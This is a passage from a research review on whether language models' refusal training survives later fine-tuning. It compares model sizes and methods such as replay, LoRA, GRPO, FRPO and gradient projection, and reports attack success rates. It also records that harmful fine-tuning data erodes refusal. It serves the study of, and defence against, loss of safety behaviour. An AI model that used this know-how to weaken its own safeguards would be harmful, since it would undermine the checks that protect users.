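With 100 unrelated abilities, the second part is 4.9% in 2,048 dimensions and 2.4% in 4,096. Protecting all 100 would reduce the possible safety gain by about 2.5% in the narrower model and 1.2% in the wider one. By this estimate, crowding reduces the gain only slightly unless the number of abilities approaches the number of dimensions. If the number of abilities grows in proportion to the dimensions, a larger model has no advantage. Random overlaps are as likely to help an ability as to harm it.

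Young reports no experiments, but proposes measuring each ability's tax rate across a family of models to see whether it falls with width. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide a rough starting point in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*. In the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, they measured one direction that separates correct from incorrect reasoning and another that separates refusing from complying. The cosine similarity between the two directions was consistently negative in the middle and late layers, averaging about −0.13, which corresponds to an angle of about 97 degrees and a tax rate of 0.017. If Young's formula applied, training could leave reasoning unchanged and still achieve 99% of the possible safety gain.

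Random directions in models of these widths would typically overlap by only about 0.02, so crowding probably does not explain all of the 0.13 overlap. The comparison is approximate because Zhu and colleagues rescaled the activity before measuring the angle. The reasoning direction may also partly reflect a difference in style, because their correct solutions came from reference answers and the incorrect ones came from the model.

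### Retention under later training

The theory of reduced interference predicts that refusal will last longer in larger models, since wide networks retained a rare task for longer between examples. Older research on forgetting is mixed. Bai and colleagues cite work by Ramasesh and colleagues from 2022 in which larger models were much less vulnerable to catastrophic forgetting. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (Farn, Su and colleagues, 2024) cites Luo and colleagues for the opposite observation, that larger models may forget more. These findings may disagree because larger models usually start with higher scores and so have more points to lose.

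Ji and colleagues repeated their rebound experiment, which ends with training on opposing data, on Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. In larger models, the scores fell faster at first and more slowly later. The researchers conclude that elasticity grows with model size, though this doesn't follow from their theorem about dataset sizes.

Fine-tuning models on harmless data is a better test of capacity than fine-tuning them on data that contradicts their safety training, because researchers can measure the new skill and refusal separately. When the data contradicts safety training, a drop in refusal could mean that the model forgot that training or that it learned the new behaviour. Larger models often need fewer examples to learn something new, so they may stop refusing sooner even if they have room for both.

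Farn and colleagues ran such a test by fine-tuning chat models with LoRA on four kinds of harmless data (step-by-step reasoning, medical dialogue, code and tool use), with three random seeds for each. Among Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, the smaller ones lost more safety, but the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model lost more than the 2-billion-parameter one. Larger models generally improved more on the new tasks, which might explain the larger Gemma model's greater loss of safety. The Qwen result fits a capacity explanation better, because the larger Qwen models lost less safety even though larger models generally learned more.

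A second comparison within Qwen2.5 did not show that advantage. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the 3- and 7-billion-parameter chat models on 10,000 harmless examples of long reasoning in mathematics, code and other subjects.

| Test | 3B before | 3B after | 7B before | 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests fulfilled (%) | 10.0 | 20.3 | 13.3 | 25.3 |
| Accuracy on safety questions (%) | 69.1 | 57.9 | 79.5 | 76.5 |
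| Accuracy on GPQA (%) | 29.7 | 28.6 | 33.3 | 35.7 |

Harmful answers rose by 10.3 percentage points in the smaller model and 12.0 in the larger. The difference is five of the 300 requests, which could easily be chance. The larger model did keep more of its safety knowledge, as measured by multiple-choice questions. At both sizes, a simple classifier applied to the fine-tuned model's internal activity could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones with 98% accuracy. This suggests that fine-tuning disrupted both models' access to that distinction, and gives no sign that the smaller model had run out of room to represent harm.

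Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model twice, and neither run showed what they call reasoning-induced misalignment. They apply that term only when safety falls while reasoning holds steady or improves, so the model may still have become less safe if its reasoning also declined. Results differed at least as much between model families as between model sizes. After fine-tuning on the same data, Ministral 3 3B was no more likely to fulfil harmful requests, although its reasoning became substantially worse.

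### Safety scores that level off at 4 billion parameters

A much larger survey, *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), measured safety at different model sizes but did not test how long it lasts. It ran 121 models through 46 tests of safety, security and privacy. In the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, the overall score rose steeply up to about 4 billion parameters and then levelled off. Qwen3.5, for example, scored 59.0 at 0.8 billion parameters, 73.4 at 4 billion and 76.3 at 27 billion. The researchers suggest that smaller models may lack the capacity to generalise safety principles, and that above about 4 billion parameters the method of safety training matters more.

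The overall score averages nine areas, including factual accuracy, secure code and privacy, so it says little about refusal in particular. In the area closest to refusal, which tests how models handle harmful content, Qwen3.5 scored 86.6 at 9 billion parameters and 85.6 at 27 billion. (Deniz and colleagues use "safety tax" for something else again, the tendency of models that resist harmful requests to refuse harmless ones.)

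These scores don't measure durability, because the researchers did not fine-tune the models and test them again. Two models can refuse equally well at first but differ in how easily they stop refusing when fine-tuned. This happened with Guo and colleagues' two Llama models with extra safety training, which were the same size. A plateau in the starting score therefore doesn't show whether a 27-billion-parameter model would keep refusing for longer than a 4-billion-parameter one.

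### Separating size from other differences

It is hard to control for the amount of safety training when comparing released models, because developers rarely publish that amount and may train the small and large models in a family differently. Researchers who do the safety training themselves still have to choose between giving every model the same data and training until all the models refuse equally often. If they use the same data, a larger model may learn to refuse more reliably, and if they match refusal rates, the smaller models will probably have received more training. Running the experiment both ways would show whether the choice affects the result.

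The step size causes a similar problem. Larger models usually need smaller steps, so using one step size for every model may disturb the largest most. Kim and colleagues removed most of the unsafe responses in a model of fixed size just by improving the training settings, an effect as large as many of the differences between sizes. LoRA doesn't solve this, because an update confined to 32 directions covers about 3% of the directions in a weight matrix 1,000 wide but less than 1% in one 4,000 wide. Researchers could try several step sizes for each model and choose the one that best teaches the new skill before measuring refusal.

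To test whether larger models have room for both, researchers would compare models that differ in width but share the same design and pretraining data. They would measure refusal both when every model has learned the new skill equally well and after equal numbers of updates. They would also teach the models a harmless habit at the same stage as refusal, with a similar number of examples, to see whether any advantage of size is specific to safety. For the alignment tax, they would compare how much skill the models lose for an equal gain in safety, using a control trained on harmless answers of the same length and style.

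Experiments should also vary the amount of harmless data, from a hundred examples to enough to strain the smallest model's capacity. If capacity is the cause, small and large models should keep refusal about equally well at first, and the small ones should fall behind as the data increases. Restoring refusal in a small model should then damage the new skill. If the small models fall behind after only a hundred examples, and training on a few refusals restores refusal without damaging the new skill, their size matters for some reason other than limited capacity.

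## Methods that keep safety behaviour through later training

Most methods for protecting refusal don't change the model's size. If such a method preserves refusal while the model still learns the new task, the model must have had room for both. It is harder to tell whether training without the method overwrites refusal or only disrupts access to it, and whether a method helps to distinguish the two depends on what it keeps fixed.

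### Replaying safety examples

A developer can mix some refusals into the new training data, a technique known as replay. *Unforgotten Safety* compares it with other methods from research on catastrophic forgetting. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on 10,000 safety examples, then fine-tuned it with LoRA on 5,000 school mathematics problems or 10,000 coding tasks. For the replay methods, they also used a store of safety examples equal in size to 5% of the new data.

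One of these methods, dark experience replay, records the raw scores that the safe model gave to possible next tokens on each stored example. It then penalises any change in those scores, with λ setting the strength of the penalty:

loss = loss on the new task + λ × ‖current scores − recorded scores‖²

The table gives attack success rates averaged over three safety tests, along with scores on the new task.

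| Method | What it protects | ASR after mathematics (%) | Mathematics score (%) | ASR after code (%) | Code score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Nothing | 66.0 | 24.8 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
| Dark experience replay | Scores on stored safety examples | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.5 | 18.9 |
| A-GEM | Loss on stored safety examples | 0.9 | 22.6 | 0.4 | 20.7 |
| Learning without forgetting | Internal state on the new data | 2.7 | 20.4 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
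| MagMax | The largest parameter changes | 16.0 | 22.8 | 9.3 | 14.6 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Individual parameters | 44.8 | 23.8 | 8.7 | 8.5 |

With A-GEM, the model learned code as well as it did under ordinary fine-tuning and still refused almost every harmful request. A 7-billion-parameter model can therefore hold both refusal and this coding skill. The mathematics test had only 500 problems, so any one method's small drop in score could be due to chance, but all five methods lowered the score.

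Replay can also make a model too cautious. When 10% of the mathematics data was harmful, dark experience replay held the attack success rate to 2.3%, compared with 76.7% under ordinary fine-tuning. But the model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with 1.3%. Storing 50 safety examples instead of 250 raised the attack success rate only to 3.5%.

In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) tested which safety examples work best by adding between 50 and 1,000 of them to 20,000 Alpaca examples. They trained Llama 2 7B on the mixture and had another model rate its responses from 0 (harmless) to 4. The average rating was 2.37 without safety examples. Adding 100 random safety examples lowered it to 1.84, and adding 100 refusals chosen to resemble known cases of each kind of harm lowered it to 1.39, a 41% reduction. The abstract gives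 the extra data as 0.05%, but 100 examples added to 20,000 is 0.5%. The 41% figure comes from a single selection of examples, and the same procedure did slightly worse with 150 examples (1.44).

Results averaged over repeated selections are more reliable. With 100 examples, covering the kinds of harm evenly hardly helped (1.82), while doing so using only refusals brought the score to 1.59. Whether the examples showed a refusal mattered most, as we would expect if one mechanism handles many kinds of harm. By 1,000 examples, the choice of examples made little difference, and the models refused more harmless requests. The main runs appear to start from the pretrained Llama 2, so they mostly show how few examples a model needs to learn refusal alongside other data. In a chat version of Llama 3, which already had safety training, 100 evenly spread refusals also beat 100 random examples, by 0.70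 to 0.83.

### Protecting parameters or outputs

Replay can't separate overwriting from disturbed access, because fresh refusals would repair either. Elastic weight consolidation is more informative. It estimates how much each parameter matters for safety and penalises changes to the important ones:

penalty = (λ/2) × Σ F_i × (θ_i − θ_i,safe)²

F_i is the parameter's entry on the diagonal of the Fisher matrix. The penalty is the curvature estimate of forgetting, but it treats each parameter separately. If later training destroys refusal by overwriting a set of important parameters, penalising changes to them should help.

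The penalty worked badly in *Unforgotten Safety*. The attack success rate still reached 44.8% after training on mathematics. The result was better after training on code, but the coding score fell by more than half. Bach and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on four tasks in a row and averaged the attack success rate over the four stages. The penalty lowered this average from 36.7% to 17.4% in Qwen2.5 7B, but only from 44.2% to 40.2% in Llama 3.1 8B.

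These failures don't rule out overwriting, because the penalty may protect the wrong parameters. It ignores how parameters act together. If researchers compute F from fixed refusals, the penalty would also give the least protection to the refusals the model has learned best, because those have the smallest gradients.

Learning without forgetting uses no safety examples. While the model trains on mathematics problems, the method penalises changes in its final internal state on those problems. This kept the attack success rate at 2.7%. The penalty applied only to mathematics but also preserved refusals, which suggests that ordinary fine-tuning disturbs something that all prompts share, like the shared shift that Palit and colleagues found when models lost access to facts. But the method may simply have made the model learn less, since its mathematics score was the lowest in the table. In Bach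 and colleagues' experiments, a similar penalty on changes in the model's predictions barely helped, and Qwen2.5's attack success rate was still 33.5%.

### Restricting or flattening the update

LoRA limits the update itself. It freezes each weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds:

new W = W + B × A

When W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and the update is confined to 32 directions, LoRA's matrices B and A together hold about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6% as many as W. Guo and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on harmless Alpaca examples. They also tested ASAM, a version of sharpness-aware minimization that scales its search for steep directions to the size of each parameter. Before fine-tuning, Llama had an attack success rate of 6.2% and an MMLU score of 68.6%, while Qwen had an attack success rate of 7.3% and an MMLU score of 74.3%.

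| Model | Method | ASR after 100 examples (%) | ASR after 5,000 examples (%) | MMLU after 5,000 examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Full fine-tuning | 75.4 | 71.2 | 28.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LoRA | 2.4 | 44.8 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ASAM | 63.3 | 68.5 | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Full fine-tuning | 63.6 | 57.9 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | LoRA | 4.5 | 9.1 | 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ASAM | 32.7 | 60.3 | 61.9 |

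After 100 examples with LoRA, both models were slightly safer than before. After 5,000, Llama had lost much of its refusal behaviour, though Qwen had hardly drifted. Guo and colleagues conclude that LoRA prevents an early disruption but not a gradual drift. Extra safety training didn't help Llama here either. A copy with 256 extra safety examples went from 0% to 24.5% after 100 Alpaca examples, far worse than the standard version.

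In the Llama result, whether refusal or general knowledge degraded more depended on the fine-tuning method. After training on 5,000 examples with LoRA, the model kept about 92% of its above-chance MMLU score but only 59% of its refusals. Full fine-tuning on the same data damaged general knowledge more than refusal. LoRA was the gentler method and is closer to what a developer would accept.

Guo and colleagues did not measure how much the models learned from Alpaca, so LoRA may protect refusal partly by learning less. The runs also differed in length. With 100 examples, LoRA made about 20 updates, full fine-tuning 25 and ASAM 50.

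ASAM's weak results are only slight evidence against the curvature account of forgetting. Guo and colleagues used ASAM to flatten the loss on the new data, whereas Watts and colleagues reduced forgetting by flattening the loss on the old task.

### Training on the model's own answers

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, known as on-policy data. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) compared it with supervised fine-tuning on answers from a larger model. The reinforcement learning method was GRPO, which samples several answers to each prompt and makes the better ones more likely. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points. The loss is an average over tasks the model was not training on, including two safety tests, so safety alone may have fallen by more or less.

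| New task | Supervised, gain | Supervised, loss elsewhere | GRPO, gain | GRPO, loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

On two of the three tasks, the model learned more with GRPO and lost nothing elsewhere, so a lack of capacity can't explain the losses under supervised training.

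Chen and colleagues explain the difference through two ways of measuring the gap between the model's probabilities p and the ideal probabilities q:

supervised training: Σ q × log(q / p)

reinforcement learning: Σ p × log(p / q)

The supervised sum is large when the model would rarely give an ideal answer. Training then has to raise the probability of that answer, however different it is from what the model usually says, and lower the probability of other answers. The reinforcement learning sum weights each answer by p, so an answer the model almost never gives hardly counts, and training mainly adjusts what the model already does.

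The paper illustrates this with two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. When the model also had two curves, supervised training pulled probability away from the old one, and the overlap with old knowledge had fallen by 0.12 by the time the model learned the new task. Reinforcement learning moved the new curve into place and left the old one almost intact. When the model had only one curve, it forgot slightly more with reinforcement learning than with supervised training (0.70 compared with 0.64), because learning the new task meant moving that curve. The advantage of on-policy data therefore disappeared when the model lacked the capacity to cover both tasks.

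Other features of reinforcement learning mattered less. Removing the usual penalty for drifting from the original model made little difference, except when Llama models were trained on instruction following. Models trained with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than GRPO, learned less but also forgot little in most cases.

The answers need to be collected again as training proceeds. Chen and colleagues found that supervised training on correct answers from the original model still caused severe forgetting, while collecting new answers at the start of each pass prevented most of it. Fraser and colleagues found that a model's own answers did little harm, but Chen and colleagues kept only the correct answers, and that selection pushes the model in a consistent direction from the first update.

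### Preparing a model before anyone fine-tunes it

Replay, LoRA and on-policy data all depend on whoever does the later training. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, change the safety training instead. Their method, FRPO, looks for a model whose reward stays high even in the worst model that later training could plausibly produce. It maximises

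(lowest average reward of any model within distance ρ) − β × KL(model, starting model)

The distance ρ limits how far later training may move the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence averaged over prompts. The β term keeps safety training itself from moving the model too far from its starting point.

Nobody could search through every nearby model, but the worst one has a simple form. It shifts probability towards the answers with the lowest reward. For a chosen strength λ, the first term can then be replaced by

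−λ × log(average of e^(−r/λ))

where r is the reward for one answer and the average covers the answers that the current model gives to a prompt. Low rewards make e^(−r/λ) large, so bad answers dominate the average. As λ grows, the expression approaches the ordinary average reward and the method becomes GRPO.

Suppose one model earns a reward of 1 on 90% of its answers and 0 on the rest, and another always earns 0.88. Ordinary training favours the uneven model because its average reward is higher, at 0.9. At λ = 0.2, the uneven model scores only 0.45, while the steady one still scores 0.88. A little fine-tuning could make the uneven model's zero-reward answers more common, but the steady model has no such answers to amplify.

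Sabbaghi and colleagues used FRPO and GRPO to train Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. The two methods produced similarly safe models, but those trained with FRPO refused more harmful requests after fine-tuning on Alpaca or school mathematics. Mistral learned the mathematics about equally well with either method, scoring 56.2% with FRPO and 55.5% with GRPO. FRPO also beat GRPO across 48 combinations of dataset, step size and other settings, and required no extra computation. However, when the later training was reinforcement learning for helpfulness, the settings that best preserved safety made the model slightly less helpful.

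FRPO also protected a skill unrelated to safety. A Qwen model was trained on mathematics and then, with LoRA, on 25,000 coding examples. The coding training lowered its mathematics score from 73.0% to 42.3% when the mathematics training had used GRPO, but only to 64.5% when it had used FRPO with λ = 2. Both versions reached about 62% on code. A recently learned skill can therefore be fragile even if it is unrelated to refusal, and LoRA did not prevent its loss.

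The theory also predicted that a good value of λ should rise in proportion to the spread of the rewards. The spread was about ten times larger in mathematics than in safety, and the best λ was 2 for mathematics and 0.2 for safety. Sharpness-aware minimization, which optimizes for flatness in the parameters rather than the predictions, preserved safety better than plain GRPO but less well than FRPO.

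### Choosing gentler examples

Bach and colleagues filter the data and leave the training method unchanged. In each batch, they discard examples with an unusually high or low loss, compute the gradient size for each remaining example, and train on the 20% of the batch whose gradient sizes are closest to the median. The table shows attack success rates averaged over four tasks learned in sequence.

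| Model | All examples (%) | Random fifth (%) | Selected fifth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.7 | 31.1 | 10.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2 | 31.9 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.6 | 11.8 | 6.0 |

Using fewer examples accounts for between a fifth and a half of the improvement, and the selection itself must account for the rest. Selection did not noticeably lower average task scores in any of the three models, but it required 51% more computation. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients made the models even safer but lowered their scores on the new tasks by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

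Bach and colleagues, who attribute the damage to elasticity, argue that the kind of example matters more than the size of its gradient, because capping the gradients barely helped (31.2% in Qwen2.5). That test is weak because their optimizer, AdamW, already rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients. A cap may therefore hardly change how far the parameters move, and large-gradient examples could still do damage just by moving the model further.

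### Projections and separate adapters

A-GEM, which did so well on code, corrects each update that would harm safety. It computes the gradient g of the new task and the gradient s of the loss on stored safety examples. If the two conflict, meaning that g · s is negative, it removes the conflicting part:

corrected g = g − (g · s / ‖s‖²) × s

If g is (3, −1) and s is (0, 1), the corrected gradient is (3, 0). The update keeps everything that doesn't oppose safety.

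Springer and colleagues argue that such projections offer false reassurance, because curvature can turn later updates back towards harm. This objection is strongest against methods that choose the safe directions only once, at the start. A-GEM recomputes them at every step, and the attack success rate was below 1% after training on mathematics, which suggests that recomputing can be enough. The rate reached 16.6% when 10% of the data was harmful, because such data directly counteracts safety training.

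A projection can also fail if no directions are specific to safety. SafeLoRA projects a LoRA update onto the directions that distinguish a chat model from its pretrained version. With 10% harmful data, its attack success rate was 24.4% after training on mathematics and 72.4% after training on film reviews. Ordinary fine-tuning on the reviews gave a rate of 78.3%. This may be because such directions carry both useful and harmful learning, as Ponkshe and colleagues found.

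*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) describes the reverse projection, which aims to reduce the alignment tax. It removes the part of each safety gradient that lies along directions important for general ability, and re-estimates those directions at regular intervals during training. The share of the gradient it removes could help test Young's prediction that crowding eases in wider models.

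A developer can also give each task its own parameters instead of correcting updates. O-LoRA trains a separate adapter (a pair of thin matrices like those in LoRA) for every task and keeps the adapters' directions at right angles. In Bach and colleagues' experiments, O-LoRA lowered the attack success rate to 16.5% in Qwen2.5, 23.3% in Llama and 6.8% in Qwen3. Average task performance fell by 3.4 points in Qwen2.5 but rose in the other two models.

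O-LoRA separates the updates for new tasks from each other, but not from the earlier safety training. Its benefit for refusal may therefore come from restricting updates in general. The adapters also add their outputs to the same residual stream, so they can interfere with each other even though their parameters are separate. Separate experts, which are blocks of parameters that a router activates for suitable inputs, would have the same problem, and the router would also have to detect harmful requests phrased as mathematics questions.

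### Safety data in pretraining

Another approach, suggested by the theory of rare tasks, is to make safety examples common from the start of training. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) reports that models trained this way became only slightly more harmful after fine-tuning on school mathematics, while the increase was much larger in models that had learned safety only at the instruction stage. The training data for one of these models, SafeLM, included harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger. The worst pages became refusals or educational articles.

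In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) confirmed the advantage by giving the same safety fine-tuning to SafeLM and SmolLM2, an ordinary model of the same size (1.7 billion parameters). But SafeLM averaged only 27.4% on tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics, well below SmolLM2, a gap that looks like capacity competition.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* compares models of the same size, each trained on 600 billion tokens, with the rewritten material introduced at different points. The model that received it from the beginning averaged 37.2% on general tests, and the one that never received it averaged 36.1%. Safety data did not displace other abilities in these models, so SafeLM's low scores probably have another cause.

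Shang and colleagues also transferred SafeLM's robustness to SmolLM2. SmolLM2 wrote its own responses to the safety material, SafeLM supplied its probabilities for each next token, and SmolLM2 trained to match them. After the usual safety fine-tuning and then training on mathematics, its attack success rate rose by 5.0 points, compared with 11.6 for a copy that had the safety fine-tuning but not the transfer. The transferred model averaged 48.2% on the general tests, so a model with 1.7 billion parameters can refuse fairly robustly and still have much more general ability than SafeLM. The transferred model received more safety training than the copy, but the researchers found that the method worked well only when the teacher was safety-pretrained and the student wrote the responses.

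Leaving harmful material out of pretraining did not help. In the timing experiment, the model pretrained only on safe text was the least safe before instruction tuning. The earlier the rewritten material entered training, the more easily a simple classifier could separate safe from harmful text using the model's internal activations. A model probably needs to be able to recognise harmful content to refuse it.

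### Whether extra capacity protects refusal

None of these studies added parameters to a model while keeping everything else the same. A study could do this by widening a trained model with neurons that initially contribute nothing to its output, then giving the original and widened models the same harmless fine-tuning.

Some methods preserve safety behaviour without enlarging the model. This suggests that, at least on the tasks tested, later training disrupts access to the behaviour rather than leaving too little room for it. Guo and colleagues' LoRA runs also support this explanation, even where refusal eroded slowly. After LoRA training on 5,000 harmless examples, retraining Llama on a few refusals did not noticeably lower any of its other scores. This was true even for the copy whose BoolQ score had dropped when the researchers repaired it after full fine-tuning. Some overwriting may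 still contribute to the gradual loss of refusal.

The closest evidence for a benefit of size comes from Sabbaghi and colleagues. They used GRPO to safety-train Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on school mathematics with a wide range of settings. When fine-tuning had shifted the models' predictions by the same amount, the larger models kept more of their safety. Comparing models at equal shifts removes some of the distortion that a single step size would cause. But the larger models also kept more of their helpfulness, so the advantage was not specific to refusal. The models also differed in more than capacity.
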